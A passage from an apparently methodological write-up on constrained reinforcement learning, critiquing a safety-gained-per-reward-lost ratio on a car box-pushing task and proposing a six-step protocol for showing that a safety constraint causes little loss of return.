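That second outcome is not evidence of equivalence, because the test is designed only to find which policy is better. The test also works only with success-or-failure results, so it cannot compare returns. It could compare how often two policies violate a constraint, since each episode either contains a violation or does not.

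### Safety gained per unit of reward lost

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* uses a score for safety gained per unit of reward lost. This kind of score becomes unstable as the loss approaches zero, which is where the claim that safety does not reduce return has to be tested.

On a task where a car pushes a box, unconstrained SAC had a return of 1.50 and a safety cost of 245. The method with the best trade-off, which imitated human demonstrations, had a return of 0.76 and a cost of 88. The ratio of cost removed to return lost is about 213. But the second method's average return comes from three runs and has a standard error of 0.53. If the loss were smaller or larger by that amount, the ratio would be about 750 or 124. If the interval for the loss included zero, the ratio would have no upper limit.

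The ratio also depends on how good the unconstrained baseline is. The people who recorded the demonstrations earned a return of 7.46 on this task, about five times SAC's, with zero cost. They may have seen more of the scene than the car's sensors recorded. Even so, their result suggests that a driver can avoid all the hazards without earning less than SAC did. Separate intervals for reward and cost would give readers the same information without dividing by an uncertain number.

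### A protocol

An experiment designed to show that a constraint causes little or no loss could follow these steps:

1. Choose the margin before collecting data, based on what would matter in practice. If a warehouse can tolerate one fewer delivery in 50, a margin of 2% makes sense.
2. Decide whether the claim is about a particular trained policy or a training method. The first needs more episodes and the second needs more runs.
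3. Estimate the variation between runs in a pilot study of about five runs per method, then calculate how many new runs to train. Knopov and Shvai found that using the pilot's estimate directly gave only a 60–66% chance of certifying equivalence instead of the intended 80%. Using a cautious upper bound on the variance raised this to 78–80%, but took about one and a half times as many runs.
4. Try the same number of settings for each learner, as Patterson and colleagues advise, even if the constrained one has more settings to adjust. Then retrain the best version of each with new seeds. If σ is 5% and nine settings are equally good, the best average over three runs will be about 4% too high just by chance.
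5. Report violations beside return, with an interval for each. A policy with no violations in 50 independent episodes could still violate the constraint in nearly 6% of them.
6. Repeat the comparison at several constraint levels and plot return against violations. One level should be so loose that the constraint cannot bind, and another so tight that it must lower the best return.

The loosest and tightest constraint levels serve as checks on the experiment. If the constrained learner earns less at the loosest level, where the constraint cannot bind, the loss comes from the algorithm or the enforcement method. If its return does not fall at the tightest level, the experiment may be unable to detect a loss, and a match at the intended level is weak evidence of equivalence. The experimenter should choose the level for the main claim in advance, since testing many levels and reporting only those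 that pass makes a false claim of equivalence more likely.
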